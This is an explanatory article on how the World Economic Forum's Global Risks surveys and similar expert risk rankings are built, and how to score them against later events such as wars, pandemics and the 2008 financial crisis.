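# How well expert surveys of global risks have anticipated events, and what that means for surveys on AI risk

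## What the surveys ask, whom they ask and how a ranking is made

In a risk-perception survey, an organisation asks a group of people, usually experts or managers, which risks they consider most likely, severe or worrying, and publishes the answers as a ranking. Respondents tick boxes or give scores and rarely state a probability. The best-known example is the Global Risks Perception Survey, which underlies the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) and earlier editions going back two decades. The Forum, a Swiss foundation, publishes the report ahead of its meeting of political and business leaders in Davos each January. Company boards, insurers, officials and journalists use the ranking as a guide to what may go wrong, although the Forum states that it offers no predictions.

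Actuaries, the professionals who price insurance and pensions, have run a similar survey since 2008, and several insurers and consultancies publish their own lists. The lists look similar but come from quite different questions put to different people, so anyone comparing a ranking with later events first has to know which question the respondents were asked.

### The January 2026 edition, step by step

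The World Economic Forum defines a global risk as the possible occurrence of an event or condition that would harm "a significant proportion of global GDP, population or natural resources". For the 2026 edition it listed 33: nine economic, eight societal, six environmental, six technological and four geopolitical. Each has a written definition, but some definitions are more precise than others. An economic downturn means near-zero or slow global growth for several years, or a global contraction, which an economist could check against published figures. Societal polarisation means "present or perceived" divisions that lead to declining social stability. The entry for AI covers any negative consequences, intended or not, of advances in AI for individuals, businesses, ecosystems or economies. The entries also differ in breadth, since the one for inflation covers only inflation, while state-based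 armed conflict ranges from wars between states to coups, terrorism and assassinations.

The World Economic Forum draws its respondents from its own network in business, academia, government, international organisations and civil society. Because they are not a random sample from a defined population of experts, the margin of error used in opinion polls has no clear meaning here. For the 2026 edition, the Forum received 1,564 responses and kept 1,302. It discarded responses with no substantive answers, those that took less than two minutes, and apparent duplicates, which it identified through browser cookies and internet addresses. Of the remaining respondents, 38% worked in business, 24% in academia and about 10% in government. Europe and Northern America accounted for 56%, and Sub-Saharan Africa for less than 6%. The Forum gives every respondent the same weight, so when business people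 and government officials disagree, business people as a group have about four times as much influence on the results.

Respondents filled in the questionnaire between 12 August and 22 September 2025. The report came out on 14 January 2026, sixteen weeks after the survey closed, so January headlines about the year ahead reflect what respondents thought in August and September.

The questions covered three horizons, or periods of time, and the choice of horizon can change the answer even when the subject stays the same. For the shortest horizon, the year 2026, respondents picked the one risk out of 33 that they thought most likely to present a material crisis on a global scale, and the World Economic Forum ranked the risks by the number of picks. Geoeconomic confrontation (sanctions, tariffs and other economic weapons) came first, although only 18% of respondents picked it, followed by state-based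 armed conflict with 14% and extreme weather with 8%. Of the 33 risks, 23 drew 2% or less each.

For two and ten years ahead, respondents instead rated the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk from 1 (low) to 7 (high), once for each period. Some had dropped out by then, and 1,105 rated at least one risk. The World Economic Forum then took a simple average for each risk and sorted the averages from high to low. A risk that half the respondents score 7 and the other half score 3 therefore ranks the same as one that everybody scores 5. On the Forum's chart, all the two-year averages fall between 2.5 and 5.5, and the average gap between one risk and the next is less than a tenth of a point, so a small shift in opinion can move a risk several places.

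Respondents may interpret the word "likely" in that question differently. One may score the damage a risk would do if it happened, while another may give the same risk a lower score because it probably won't happen. At least some respondents seem to have done the latter. Natural disasters unrelated to weather, which include volcanoes and asteroid strikes, ranked 32nd over two years and last over ten, which is hard to explain by damage alone.

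Geoeconomic confrontation again came first on the two-year list, ahead of misinformation and disinformation and societal polarisation. The top three risks over ten years were all environmental: extreme weather, biodiversity loss, and critical change to Earth systems. Adverse outcomes of AI ranked 8th for 2026, 30th for the two years to 2028 and 5th for the ten years to 2036. The change of question probably explains much of the gap between 8th and 30th, which looks odd because the two-year period includes 2026. For the 2026 list each person picked one risk, so some fifty people choosing AI were enough to put it eighth. The two-year list uses an average, in which the answers of the other thousand people count equally.

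The questionnaire also asked which risks trigger which others (934 people answered) and which remedies are most promising (738 answered). The text of the report also draws on two sources that were not used in the global ranking. One was a series of interviews and workshops held between May and November 2025. The other was the Executive Opinion Survey, in which over 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies chose the five risks most likely to threaten their own country over the next two years. News stories about "the top risk" for a particular country are usually based on the Executive Opinion Survey.

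### What the Forum changed, and which comparisons it broke

Up to the 2021 edition, respondents gave each risk two scores over a ten-year horizon, one for likelihood and one for impact. The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2020* (2020) used a scale of 1 to 5 for both and ranked the risks separately on each. Weapons of mass destruction ranked second for impact but outside the top ten for likelihood, while data fraud or theft ranked sixth for likelihood but outside the top ten for impact. Readers could see from the two rankings that respondents considered weapons of mass destruction a grave but improbable risk, and data fraud a likely one with more bearable effects.

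The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2022* (2022) dropped that method. Respondents instead chose nine risks from a list of 37 and ranked them by the damage they might do within ten years. The Forum awarded nine points for each first place, eight for each second place and so on, and added up the points. It argued that people can rank risks with more confidence than they can rate them. Under this scoring, a risk that every respondent considered the tenth worst would have scored nothing.

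By the time of the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* (2024), respondents had also stopped putting nine risks in order and were scoring severity from 1 to 7.

| Edition | Risks on the list | What respondents did for the main ranking | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 30 | Scored likelihood and impact, each from 1 to 5 | Ten years |
| 2022 | 37 | Chose nine risks and ordered them by severity | Ten years |
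| 2024 | 34 | Scored severity from 1 to 7 | Two and ten years |
| 2025 and 2026 | 33 | Scored severity from 1 to 7 | Two and ten years |

Nothing in this table directly replaces the old likelihood ranking. The closest match is the question about the coming year, but the old ranking covered ten years, and the newer question has also changed. For the 2024 edition, respondents could choose up to five crises from a separate list of 20. For the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025), they chose one from the main list of 33. Percentages from the two years can't be compared directly, because each respondent could choose more crises in the 2024 edition.

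The list of risks also changes between editions. The World Economic Forum's January 2023 edition listed 32 risks. Later that year the Forum added seven, among them censorship and surveillance, critical change to Earth systems, the erosion of human rights, and shortages of talent or labour. It also separated AI from a broader entry for frontier technologies, so AI has its own rank only from the 2024 edition onwards. And it removed entries that described failures of governance, including failure to mitigate climate change and failure to adapt to it, reasoning that the list should name risks but not the inaction that makes them worse. "Climate action failure" had ranked first for impact in 2020, but it can't be tracked past 2023, and its removal doesn't show that experts became less worried about it.

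Moving a risk from one category to another distorts any count by category. In the same revision, the World Economic Forum moved misinformation and disinformation from the societal risks to the technological ones. That change can by itself add a technological risk to a top ten, even if no respondent changes their mind. Inequality shows the same effect over a longer period. A panellist quoted in the World Economic Forum's *How have the world's risks changed in the past 20 years* (2025) said that societal risks had ranked on top throughout the report's twenty years, and also that inequality and lack of economic opportunity, which now count as societal, could well be called economic.

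Renaming a risk can distort comparisons between years as much as adding or removing one, and cyber risk is the best recent example. For the 2025 edition, the World Economic Forum changed "Cyber insecurity" to "Cyber espionage and warfare" and moved cybercrime to an economic entry on crime. For the 2026 edition, it restored the old name, with a definition that again includes ransomware, data theft and online fraud. Cyber insecurity entered the top ten for the coming year in that edition. Respondents may have grown more worried, but they were also rating a more broadly defined risk.

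The World Economic Forum maintains that the fundamental concept of each risk has stayed broadly consistent, though in 2020 it warned that risks "may not be strictly comparable across years". The 2025 and 2026 editions are the most comparable recent pair, because they use the same scale, the same horizons and, apart from cyber risks, nearly the same list. Geoeconomic confrontation rose from ninth to first on the two-year ranking between these editions, and no change of method explains the rise. However, the number of people scoring severity also rose, from 780 to 1,105, and the two groups were not necessarily the same people.

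### The actuaries' survey and other business surveys

The Actuaries' Emerging Risks Survey began as an offshoot of the Forum's work. In 2008 a loose international network of actuaries who work in risk management collected 86 responses to a first questionnaire (Society of Actuaries, 2008). The organisers used the 23 core risks that the Forum had published in January 2007 rather than asking respondents to come up with their own. North American actuarial societies have sponsored the survey since. It is much smaller than the Forum's. Rudolph (2024), in *17th Annual Survey of Emerging Risks*, counted 133 participants for November 2023, 81% of them in North America, and the Society of Actuaries' *Annual Survey Reveals Risk Managers’ Concerns* gives 201 for November 2024.

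*Emerging Risks Survey* (Rudolph, 2022), a user guide by the consultant who conducted the survey, explains that respondents answered four questions from a list that still had 23 risks. They named the top current risk, up to five top emerging risks, the most important of those five, and up to three pairs of risks that might interact. The results for each question are shares that add up to 100%, so if a banking scare adds ten percentage points to financial volatility, the other risks must lose ten points between them, even if nobody fears them less. The Forum's severity scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, so all 33 averages can rise or fall together. In 2026, for example, the Forum reported that the two-year score of every environmental risk had dropped, whereas the actuaries' figures could only have shown those risks taking a smaller share of the answers.

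The actuaries rebuilt their survey for January 2026 and shortened the list to 17 risks. *2026 Emerging Risk Survey Results* (Bean and Hall, 2026) reports over 350 responses, more than 100 of them from chief risk officers, chief actuaries and other senior people who had received a personal invitation. Respondents said which risk would have the greatest impact on their own organisation in 2026, and which would have the greatest impact three or more years ahead. The Forum asks about impact on the world, and a risk can badly hurt an insurer while having little global effect. Financial volatility ranked first among current risks, with 25.1%. Adverse outcomes of AI ranked first among emerging risks, followed by financial volatility, geoeconomic and globalisation shifts, cyber events and demographic shifts.

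Climate change, which had tied with war for first place among the emerging risks of 2025, was missing from that top five. Bean and Hall suggest that insurers now model climate risk so routinely that they no longer think of it as emerging, and that newer worries have displaced it. Both explanations are plausible, but a change in how the survey defines climate change could also have contributed. The old entry covered extreme events as well as gradual change, even though tropical storms and severe weather also had separate entries. The new entry covers only long-term change, so respondents who think of climate mainly in terms of storms and fires have less reason to choose it.

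Insurance companies also run such surveys. In the German insurer Allianz's yearly Risk Barometer, risk managers, brokers and other specialists name the main risks to business. The French insurer AXA's Future Risks Report compares experts' answers with those of the general public. Like the actuaries' survey, these reflect the worries of people whose job is to insure or protect companies.

### Analysts' lists, forecasting tournaments and some basic terms

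Some January rankings involve no survey. The political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group publishes a list of top risks each year that a few of its analysts write and rank themselves. They can name a country, a leader or an election, whereas a survey with 33 fixed entries has to stay general. Because there is no sample to examine and no averaging of answers, the list's value depends on the analysts' judgement.

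A forecasting tournament is further removed from all of these. Its organisers ask for probabilities on resolvable questions, which have a date and a criterion by which anyone can later determine the answer. "Will the World Health Organization declare a new international health emergency before the end of 2028?" is resolvable, whereas no later event can settle "How severe is the risk of infectious disease over the next two years?" A participant's forecast of 20% can therefore be scored against the outcome, which is not possible with a severity rating of 5 out of 7.

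A base rate is how often a given kind of event has happened in the past. If a commuter's train was late on three of the last twenty mornings, the base rate is 15%, which is a starting point for estimating the chance that it will be late tomorrow. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events then happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated at 20% if it rains on about one in five of the days given a 20% chance of rain. Checking calibration takes many forecasts, because one day's weather cannot show whether 20% was the right probability. Severity scores cannot be checked this way because they are not probabilities.

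Two biases can pull answers away from the base rate, in both surveys and tournaments. Salience bias means giving a risk more weight because it is vivid or much discussed, as when a swimmer worries about sharks but not about the current. Recency bias means giving a risk more weight because something like it has just happened. A household shows this bias when it buys flood insurance the month after a flood, then lets it lapse after a few dry years. Rudolph saw recency bias in his own respondents' answers about energy prices. Giving weight to recent events is not always a mistake, though. Further tremors are more likely for a while after a large earthquake, so it is reasonable to worry more that week.

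## How to score a ranking against what happened

Readers can check a ranking against events, even though severity scores can't turn out right or wrong. If respondents ranked one risk first and another twentieth for the coming decade, a reader can check ten years later whether the top-ranked risk happened and the other didn't. The result depends on the scorer's choices, especially what counts as a risk "happening". If the definition is loose enough, nearly every risk on the list happens and any ranking looks good.

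### The steps in order

The scorer first chooses the edition, question, time horizon and start date. The question matters because one edition can contain several rankings, and the same risk can be high on one and low on another, as AI was in 2026. Counting events from the end of fieldwork tests the respondents' foresight, while counting from publication day tests what a reader could have gained from the report, since readers in January already know what happened in the autumn.

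The scorer writes an occurrence criterion for every risk on the list before looking at any events. Low-ranked risks need one too, because the scorer can't count a miss without first defining it. A usable criterion has a threshold, a deadline and a data source. "An energy crisis" has none of these, whereas "the average annual price of Brent crude rises by at least 50% in any year before 2029, according to the US Energy Information Administration" has all three. The American funder Open Philanthropy points out that, over long horizons, a figure that an agency measures reliably today may no longer be reliable when the forecast falls due. It helps to name a second source in advance. The scorer also has to decide whether to count events already under way at the start, since ranking an ongoing war highly takes no foresight.

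Two people then code the outcomes separately, ideally without having seen the ranking. They mark each risk as occurred, not occurred or impossible to decide, and where they disagree the scorer reports both totals. After the coding, the scorer applies a cut-off chosen beforehand, such as the top five, to the ranking, counts hits, misses and false alarms, and compares the result with a naive benchmark.

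### Formulas, and what chance alone yields

Two ratios summarise the counts:

hit rate = hits ÷ (hits + misses)

precision = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms)

Suppose that 12 of 30 listed risks occur and that the top five includes three of them. The ranking then has three hits, two false alarms and nine misses, which gives a hit rate of 25% (3 of 12) and a precision of 60% (3 of 5). People often quote the 60% and call it the hit rate. The actual hit rate looks poor partly because five picks can include at most five of the twelve risks that occurred, so the highest possible hit rate here is 42%.

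Neither figure means much until the scorer knows what blind guessing would have achieved. There are 142,506 ways to choose five risks from 30. If 12 of the 30 occur, a random five contains two hits on average (5 × 12 ÷ 30). The chance of exactly k hits is

C(12, k) × C(18, 5 − k) ÷ C(30, 5)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Four or more hits come up about 7% of the time, and three or more about 30% of the time. A top five with three hits is therefore weak evidence of foresight, and even four hits would be suggestive at best. Pooling several editions helps less than it seems to, because consecutive editions repeat many of the same risks and their ten-year windows overlap. One pandemic can count as a hit or a miss in ten editions at once.

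Spearman's rank correlation uses the whole list and needs no cut-off. It suits outcomes that come in degrees, such as deaths or lost output. The scorer ranks the risks by the damage they did, takes the difference d between each risk's two ranks, and computes

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of risks. The result runs from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). If respondents ranked five risks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the damage put them in the order 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ is 0.8. That sounds impressive, but with only five risks a random order does at least as well about one time in fifteen. The short formula also assumes that there are no ties. If many risks did no measurable damage, they share a rank, and the scorer has to use the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks.

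The Brier score is the standard measure for probability forecasts:

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ(p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and N is the number of forecasts. Someone who gives 80% to an event that happens scores 0.04, and someone who gives it 20% scores 0.64. In the example with 12 occurrences out of 30, a forecaster who knew only the overall rate and gave every risk 40% would score 0.24, and a better-informed forecaster should score lower.

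A ranking doesn't include the probabilities needed to compute a Brier score. Respondents could rank one risk as more likely than another whether they gave both about a 90% chance or about a 2% chance. Likelihood scores don't solve this problem. Across the 28 risks in the 2015 edition, the average score was a little under 5 on a scale from 1 ("very unlikely") to 7 ("very likely"). If 1 means 0%, 7 means 100% and the scale is linear, respondents expected more than 60% of the risks to materialise within ten years. Nobody asked them whether they meant that, so a Brier score computed this way would partly reflect how the scorer chose to convert the answers into probabilities.

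### The 2015 edition, ten years on

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2015* (2015) is a good test case because respondents rated likelihood directly and its ten-year window has closed. Between mid-July and the end of September 2014, 896 people scored each of 28 risks on how likely it was to occur globally within ten years and how large its global impact would be if it did. *Top 10 global risks 2015* (Cann, 2015), written for the Forum, reported that interstate conflict came first for likelihood, followed by extreme weather, failure of national governance, state collapse or crisis, and high structural unemployment. The top five for impact were water crises, infectious diseases, weapons of mass destruction, interstate conflict, and failure of climate-change adaptation.

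The table codes all nine risks from January 2015 over two years and over ten, using a strict criterion. The last column lists events that a more lenient coder could accept under the Forum's own definitions. The totals only illustrate the method, because any thresholds written now come after the events and so break the rule about writing criteria first.

| Risk and rank | Strict criterion | By January 2017 | By January 2025 | What a lenient coder could count |
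|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate conflict (likelihood 1, impact 4) | Two states' armies fight openly, with 1,000 battle deaths in a year | No | Yes: Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, 2022 | Sanctions between Russia and the West since 2014 |
| Extreme weather (likelihood 2) | A weather disaster kills at least 1,000 people | Yes: heatwaves in India and Pakistan, 2015 | Yes | Any very costly storm |
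| Failure of national governance (likelihood 3) | None possible | Unscorable | Unscorable | Corruption or deadlock in almost any country |
| State collapse or crisis (likelihood 4) | An armed group takes the capital from a recognised government | No | Yes: Kabul, 2021 | Any coup or civil war |
| Structural unemployment (likelihood 5) | The global rate stays a full percentage point above its 2014 level for two years | No | No | Unemployment of about 25% in Greece in 2015 |
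| Water crises (impact 1) | A shortage harms several countries, and no other listed risk covers it | No | No | Cape Town's near-loss of piped water, 2018 |
| Infectious diseases (impact 2) | A new outbreak kills a million people | No | Yes: COVID-19 | Zika, 2016 |
| Weapons of mass destruction (impact 3) | One attack kills at least 1,000 people | No | No | Chemical attacks in Syria |
| Failure of climate-change adaptation (impact 5) | None possible | Unscorable | Unscorable | Any flood that overwhelms a city's defences |

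Over ten years, the strict coder finds three hits in the top five for likelihood, one false alarm (unemployment) and one item that can't be scored. Over two years, only extreme weather remains a hit. The lenient coder counts all five as hits over both periods, and most were already happening at publication.

The two coders first disagree about interstate conflict. The World Economic Forum's definition covers any dispute between states that escalates into almost any kind of conflict, including cyber attacks and trade or currency wars. Sanctions therefore qualify, as does the trade war between the United States and China that began in 2018. A coder who requires fighting could still count eastern Ukraine in early 2015, where Russian troops took part although Moscow denied it. State collapse raises a problem of dates. Houthi forces seized Sanaa, the capital of Yemen, in September 2014, in the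 last weeks of fieldwork, and the war that followed killed people throughout the two-year window. The score for water crises depends on whether the droughts in southern Africa in 2015 and 2016 and in the Horn of Africa from 2020 are classed under water, food or weather. Careful coding can't settle whether national governance failed, because the Forum's definition only repeats the risk's name and the examples listed with it.

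To compare the three strict hits with chance, the scorer also needs to score the rest of the list. Under similarly strict criteria, roughly eight other risks occurred during the decade: natural catastrophes, terrorist attacks, involuntary migration, food crises, an energy price shock, high inflation, cyber attacks and data theft. That makes about 12 of 28. Five risks picked at random would then include 2.1 hits on average, and three or more about 36% of the time, so the strict result is quite compatible with chance. Lenient coding makes foresight even harder to show. If 26 of the 28 risks count as having occurred, all five random picks would be hits about two times in three.

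A ranking can also be compared with the previous year's list. *Global risks, the macroeconomy, and asset prices* (Costola, Donadelli and colleagues, 2022) tabulates the top fives from 2007 to 2019. The 2014 list for likelihood was income disparity, extreme weather, unemployment, climate change and cyber attacks. Income disparity and climate change can't be scored here, because in 2015 the Forum reclassified both as trends, which it regarded as certain to be occurring. Of the other three, extreme weather and cyber attacks happened by 2025 (the NotPetya malware of 2017 disabled companies across the world), but a lasting rise in unemployment did not. Reprinting the 2014 list would therefore have scored two hits out of three scorable items, against three out of four for the 2015 list. The useful comparison is between the items that changed. Respondents added interstate conflict and state collapse,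 which both happened within ten years, though neither had happened after two years on the strict criteria.

Base rates help show how much credit the success on interstate conflict deserves. The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies' *Interstate conflict is the new top concern for Global Risks 2015* (2015) looked at wars since the mid-19th century and found an average of two conflicts per decade involving at least medium-ranked powers. If such conflicts arrive independently at that rate, a ten-year window contains at least one about 86% of the time, and a two-year window about 33% of the time. A forecaster could therefore have predicted one from the historical record alone. The Centre's figure for a regional war involving a G20 country was much lower, at least one decade in five. Russia's invasion of Ukraine was such a war, so respondents who had one in mind deserve credit. We can't tell from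 the survey how many did because, as the Centre objected at the time, a single average score covers everything from a minor war to a global one.

Scoring a ten-year ranking after two years is also a little unfair. The 2015 survey asked separately for the five risks of most concern over 18 months and over ten years. Respondents were more concerned about interstate conflict, state collapse, failure of national governance and terrorism over 18 months, while water crises, failure to adapt to climate change and food crises dominated the ten-year answers. They worried about war mainly in the near term, but the largest war came in the eighth year. Their short-term worry about terrorism proved more accurate, with attacks in Paris in November 2015 and Brussels in March 2016.

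The scorer has to specify which ranking is being tested, as infectious disease shows. Respondents ranked it second for impact but outside the top ten for likelihood, so COVID-19 counts as a miss for the likelihood ranking. The impact question was conditional ("if this risk were to materialize"), and respondents judged it well, since the pandemic did more damage than nearly anything else on the list. Weapons of mass destruction ranked third for impact and second from last for likelihood. They did not cause a catastrophe, which is consistent with both rankings, so their high impact rank should not be counted as a false alarm. An impact ranking should be scored by its Spearman correlation with measured damage, using only the risks that occurred.

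### Why simple rules are hard to beat

Experts have struggled before to beat a naive benchmark, the rule that recent trends continue. In a project that ran for almost 20 years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked a range of experts to forecast political and economic events, and he published the results in a 2005 book. Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment* that each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and the experts divided ten points among them by likelihood. Those points convert directly into probabilities, so Tetlock could score the experts against the trend rule and other simple rules.

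He repeated the point at Davos in January 2017, after a year in which few people there had expected Brexit or Donald Trump's election. The World Economic Forum's *Does Davos always get things wrong?* quotes him as saying that any experts "would be very hard-pressed to beat a simple extrapolation algorithm", and that most systems fail at predicting change. Most governments, borders and growth rates change little from one year to the next, so a rule that predicts no change scores well, and an expert who predicts a change that doesn't come loses points.

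Expertise helps on some subjects. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) examined forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about matters that rarely change, looking 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes of borders. Rankings like the Forum's can't benefit much from specialists' knowledge, because respondents score risks far outside their own fields and a specialist's answer on nuclear weapons counts no more than an economist's.

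However, extrapolation can miss rare disasters. The forecast "no pandemic next year" is right in most years but gives no warning in the year a pandemic starts. Someone who would lose far more from an unexpected disaster than from a false alarm can reasonably prefer a list with several false alarms to a rule with a better average score. But they should still check whether the list includes the right disasters more often than a random draw would.

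### The network studies

*Failure dynamics of the global risk network* (Szymanski, Lin and colleagues, 2015) is the most systematic attempt to compare the Forum's ratings with events. The researchers took the 50 risks in the 2013 edition, which over 1,000 experts had scored for likelihood from 1 to 5. They used news, academic articles and Wikipedia to record whether each risk was "active" in each month from January 2000 to December 2012, which gave 7,800 data points. They also used the experts' judgements about which risks influence each other, 515 links in all.

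In their model, risks behave like house fires in a city. A house can catch fire by itself or from a burning neighbour, but its rebuilding doesn't depend on its neighbours. The researchers rescaled each likelihood score to a number L between 0 and 1 and set the chance that an inactive risk starts by itself in a given period at 1 − (1 − L)^α. Similar expressions, with β and γ in place of α, gave the chance that an active risk sets off a linked one and the chance that it stays active. They then chose the α, β and γ that made the recorded history most probable.

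The measure of fit was the log-likelihood, where values closer to zero are better. The full model scored −415.6, the model without links between risks scored −420.1, and a version that treated all risks as equally likely and equally influential scored −437.1. The ratings thus carried information about which risks were active more often. Szymanski and colleagues also tried reading the rescaled score directly as the probability that a risk would materialise within a decade. This fit almost as well as using the best value of α, and they concluded that the experts had produced a "nearly perfect forecast" of overall failure probabilities.

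This result shows that the experts' ratings agreed with the recent past, not that they forecast events. The experts gave their ratings for the 2013 edition, and the events had taken place between 2000 and 2012. Respondents who had lived through a financial crisis and years of rising inequality rated fiscal imbalances and income disparity as likely, and the model then matched those ratings to the same crisis and the same years. A forecast test would compare the 2013 ratings with events from 2013 onwards. The equal-likelihood model is also a weak baseline, because it treats income disparity and a geomagnetic storm as equally likely. A stronger baseline would predict each risk's later activity from its own earlier activity. The 7,800 data points also provide much less evidence than their number suggests, since many risks stayed active or inactive for years at a time.

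In *Evolution of the Global Risk Network Mean-Field Stability Point*, the same group (Niu, Moussawi and colleagues, 2017) later added events up to August 2017 and compared the states in which the 2013 and 2017 networks would settle if nobody intervened. Most economic risks had become less active, while illicit trade, terrorism and involuntary migration had become more so. Because the group fitted the model to the events again, this comparison also describes history and doesn't test the 2013 ratings against what followed. *Evolution of threats in the global risk network*, with data to the end of 2016, takes a more modest view of the experts, stating that people can often estimate relative probabilities adequately but are usually less precise about absolute ones. That is hard to reconcile with a nearly perfect forecast, and it gives some support to using the order of a list while ignoring the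 scores.

*Evolution of threats in the global risk network* is most useful for its explicit criteria, which other scorers can borrow or dispute. It defines an oil price shock as a change of more than $40 a barrel within a year, and a large terrorist attack as one that causes at least 100 deaths, 300 injuries or 20 deaths among children. Other choices show how much a score depends on the coder's judgment. The researchers counted the Syrian and Iraqi civil wars as interstate conflict, along with a "Cold War II" that began in 2013. With that coding, interstate conflict was active throughout 2015 and 2016, and the strict "no" in the two-year column above becomes a "yes". They also counted the destruction of Syria's chemical arsenal, an act of disarmament, as an event for weapons of mass destruction. They say their disease events caused thousands of deaths, but the list includes SARS, which killed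 fewer than 800 people.

Niu, Korniss and Szymanski (2019), in *Supervised Learning of the Global Risk Network Activation from Media Event Reports*, tested the links experts drew between risks. They built a second network of 29 risks from Wikipedia's daily news summaries for 2000 to 2014, linking two risks whenever events of both kinds belonged to the same news story. The experts' network had 170 links and the Wikipedia network had 224. The two shared 121 links, or 71% of the experts' total. Chance explains a good part of that overlap, because 224 of the 406 possible pairs were linked in the news, so 170 links drawn at random would have matched about 94. The experts clearly did better than that, which suggests they know something about how crises spread, but the test doesn't show whether they rank the crises correctly.

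### "We do not make predictions"

Publishers of risk rankings usually reply to such scoring that their rankings are not predictions. In the preface to its 2026 edition, the World Economic Forum writes that the report "does not offer predictions" and provides a range of possible futures "with a view to prevention and management". Adrian Monck gave the same answer on the Forum's behalf in *Can the World Economic Forum predict everything?*, when the advertising executive Martin Sorrell complained that nobody at Davos in January 2014 had foreseen Islamic State's advance, Ebola or the crisis in Ukraine.

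The Forum's questionnaires are hard to reconcile with this defence. In 2015 the Forum asked how likely each risk was to occur within ten years, which is asking for a forecast without asking for a numerical probability. In 2026 it asked which risk was most likely to present a material crisis that year, and its summary of the method says another part of the survey "asked respondents to predict the evolution of key aspects" of the risk landscape. The Forum also takes credit when a ranking looks good. Monck wrote that the Forum does not make predictions, then pointed to the pandemic warnings in its 2007 and 2008 editions. In 2017 the Forum cited its 2012 ranking of income disparity as the most likely risk, and its 2013 warning about digital misinformation, as evidence that its forecasts "might not be so wide of the mark after all". A publisher that can choose from dozens of risks in each of many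 editions will always find a few that came true. Income disparity also already existed in 2012, so identifying it took no foresight.

Whether the defence holds depends on how the ranking is used. When the World Economic Forum asked readers in 2015 what they had done with the reports, the most common answers included developing scenarios, preparing crisis exercises, assessing vulnerabilities and training senior decision-makers. A crisis exercise can be worthwhile even if the crisis has a 2% chance of happening, and a detailed account of how a power cut spreads is more useful to the people running it than a correct rank. The Forum also argued that perceptions reveal decision-makers' priorities, which shape their decisions. A ranking can accurately record what several hundred well-connected people worry about even if events don't confirm it.

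A risk ranking has to predict well if people use its order to decide what to prepare for first. A board that spends its budget on the top five risks and ignores number twenty is treating the list as a forecast, even if the report doesn't present it as one. Headlines about "the biggest risk of the year" encourage that reading, and the World Economic Forum has led its own announcements with the top-ranked risk. It is therefore fair to score the ranking as a forecast and to judge the scenarios by other standards.

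### Warnings that prompt prevention

A better objection to scoring is that governments may prevent a disaster by acting on a good warning, which the scorer would then record as a false alarm. Niu and colleagues allow for this in their account of the risk network, where some risks become less likely as governments, organisations and people build resilience. But their data can't show whether a risk fell because people acted or would have fallen anyway.

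The millennium bug is the familiar example. In the late 1990s programmers warned that computers storing years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies spent enormous sums on repairs, and little went wrong. Many of the programmers think the repairs prevented serious failures. Sceptics reply that countries that spent far less also had few failures. The outcome alone can't settle whether the warning was good, because both sides agree on what happened.

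A scorer can count a risk that didn't occur as a false alarm and note in a separate column that prevention may have averted it. An entry in that column should require a specific measure, evidence that it was taken after the warning and before the danger had passed, and, where possible, a comparison with places that didn't take it. Structural unemployment in the 2015 list would be a candidate because governments spent heavily on protecting jobs in 2020, although they were responding to the pandemic and not to a survey from 2014. Prevention may also reduce the damage without stopping the event. If an early evacuation saves lives in a cyclone, the cyclone still counts as a hit, and the lower death toll appears only in a measure of impact.

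A warning can also help cause the event it predicts. If depositors read that a bank is likely to fail, they may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. The forecaster then gets credit for an event that the forecast helped to cause. A worldwide survey rarely names a target specific enough to have this effect.

A risk that respondents ranked high may fail to happen because the warning led people to prevent it. Prevention can't explain the error when a risk they ranked low does happen, as infectious disease did after ranking low for likelihood in 2015. When a publisher describes prevention as its purpose, it is therefore fairer to judge its rankings by their misses than by their false alarms.

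## The record on financial crises, wars and economic shocks

The World Economic Forum has ranked global risks every January since 2007, so its lists offer the longest series to compare with large events. For the editions up to 2019, Costola and colleagues list the top five risks by likelihood and by impact. Here, a risk counts as highly ranked if it was in the top five for likelihood or, in later editions, in the top five for the next year or two. A high rank for impact alone doesn't count as a forecast.

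### The financial crisis

In January 2007, twenty months before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the World Economic Forum's experts ranked a collapse in asset prices first for impact and fifth for likelihood. According to *Global Risks 2007*, they had spent the previous year assessing 23 risks over a ten-year horizon, using actuarial data where enough existed and their own judgement for the rest. The Forum noted that house prices had doubled in real terms in most mature markets over the previous decade, and that many experts feared a major correction.

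Unlike the later rankings, this one included rough probabilities, with experts placing each risk in one of five bands from below 1% to above 20%. According to Space Daily's *Risk To World Economy Rises From Climate And Disease*, they put an asset price collapse costing more than $1 trillion at the lower end of the 10% to 20% band. If that means 12%, the forecast has a Brier score of 0.77 because the collapse happened, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50% (lower is better). The estimate also looks low given that the fall in technology shares from 2000 to 2002 had wiped out several trillion dollars only a few years earlier.

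The experts were right about the size of the financial crisis. Insurance Journal (2009) reported that world stock markets fell 42% in 2008. The World Economic Forum's *How have global risks evolved?* (2015) cites 8.8 million jobs lost in the United States and a 0.6% contraction in the world economy in 2009. This remains the best forecast in the Forum's record, although the same experts had judged that nearly all of the 23 risks were getting worse and that none had improved.

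In the next edition, asset prices moved up to first place for likelihood as well. The Forum published it in January 2008, after consulting more than 100 business leaders, academics and others throughout 2007, according to Insurance-Canada.ca's *2008* (2008). The crisis had already begun. The French bank BNP Paribas froze three funds in August 2007, and customers of the British bank Northern Rock queued to withdraw their savings in September. The ranking was still useful in January 2008, because the worst months lay ahead, but it required much less foresight than the previous year's.

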